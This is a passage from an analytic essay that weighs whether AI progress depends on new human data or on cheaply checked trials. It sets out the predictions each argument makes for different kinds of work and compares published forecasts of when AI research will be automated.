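The dependence argument predicts that progress will slow first where new human data becomes scarce, while the trial argument predicts that it will speed up first where results are easy to check. Under either argument, AI should do well in mathematics, where results are easy to check and people still publish, so success there can't show which argument is right. Fields that meet only one of those conditions are more informative.

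| Kind of work | Dependence argument | Trial argument |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap checks, less new human data (routine programming) | Slows early | Among the first to accelerate |
| Cheap checks, steady human data (mathematics) | Keeps improving | Among the first to accelerate |
| Slow checks, less new human data (tax preparation, if people leave it) | Slows early | Improves slowly |
| Slow checks, steady human data (advice on law or housing) | Keeps improving | Improves slowly |

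The first row is evidence against a simple version of the dependence argument. Programmers have almost stopped posting questions on Stack Overflow, yet AI has improved faster at programming than at almost anything else. Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on its engineers' most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, although another copy of Claude judged the results.

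A defender of the dependence argument could reply that developers replaced the lost data with tasks and environments they paid people to make. Anthropic's own engineers also show Claude what went wrong each time they correct it or take over, but they have been doing this less and less often for a year because Claude needs it less. If Anthropic trains on these corrections, its supply of one kind of human data is shrinking in the area where its models are improving fastest. If progress in coding slowed, then recovered when the company hired people to produce more corrections, that would be good evidence for the argument.

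In the third row both arguments predict slow progress, so the thing to watch is whether more human examples or faster checks restore it.

### Forecasts, and which of them consider data

Forecasters have answered different questions about the pace. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, about "effective compute", which combines computing and algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing of an older one, and its algorithms need only half as much computing to get the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold. The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed both groups for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Thomas Kwa's forecast comes from an eight-parameter model that METR's *Notes* describe, and Benjamin Todd's is an extrapolation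 that Mowshowitz quotes.

| When | Who | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Experts and superforecasters in METR's pilot study | Median chance of 20% (experts) and 8% (superforecasters) that growth in effective compute will triple in speed by 2029 |
| February 2026 | Thomas Kwa | AI automates 99% of AI research and development around 2032 |
| April and May 2026 | The Forecasting Research Institute's panel | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation in 2050 (median expert) or 2047 (median superforecaster), assuming it happens this century |
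| May 2026 | Jack Clark of Anthropic | 60% chance by the end of 2028 of AI that could build its own successor without people |
| November 2026 | Benjamin Todd | Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027, and research is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year |

The pilot study's odds now look too low. ECI scores rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, so the doubling that METR found at Anthropic is much of the way to a tripling, with three years left. That doubling is for only one company, though, and the figure for all developers is 1.4.

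The shortest timescale is in Cotra's post, where a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. In a simple version of the arithmetic, each doubling of speed requires the same amount of progress. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes six months, the third takes three, and all the doublings after the first fit into the second year. This arithmetic assumes that the strength of the feedback loop is comfortably above one, which the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues does not support so far.

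Clark's forecast and the Forecasting Research Institute's are closer than they look, because Clark predicts success at one kind of work, much of it easy to check, while the panel's date depends on whichever occupation takes longest. Someone could consistently accept both dates and expect narrow acceleration long before broad acceleration. A long delay over the last few occupations would also fit the slow power law for automation in the model by Farboodi and colleagues. But the two forecasts come from different people, and the panel answered before the autumn's mathematical discoveries and METR's assessment.

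None of the forecasts in the table is explicitly conditional on the supply of human data. Those that extend a recent trend account for it only indirectly, because the trend comes from years when developers could use the existing stock of text and buy more expert work each year. If automation reduced that supply, the trend would not show it until capabilities had already begun to slow. Anthropic's list of reasons why progress might stall also leaves out a loss of the human work that produces the data, though it includes energy, chips and the possibility that no amount of computing and data can teach good research judgement.

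Those who do discuss data mostly describe it as an obstacle without attaching a date. Cunningham and colleagues cite *How to fully automate software engineering* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025), along with work by Millidge and by Farboodi and colleagues, for the view that a lack of high-quality data could hold back capabilities. A useful forecast would combine the two approaches and ask, for example, how likely AI is to match experienced tax preparers by 2030 if developers' spending on human work doubles, and how likely if it halves. Forecasters who gave nearly the same answer to both would be assuming that the trial argument is right.
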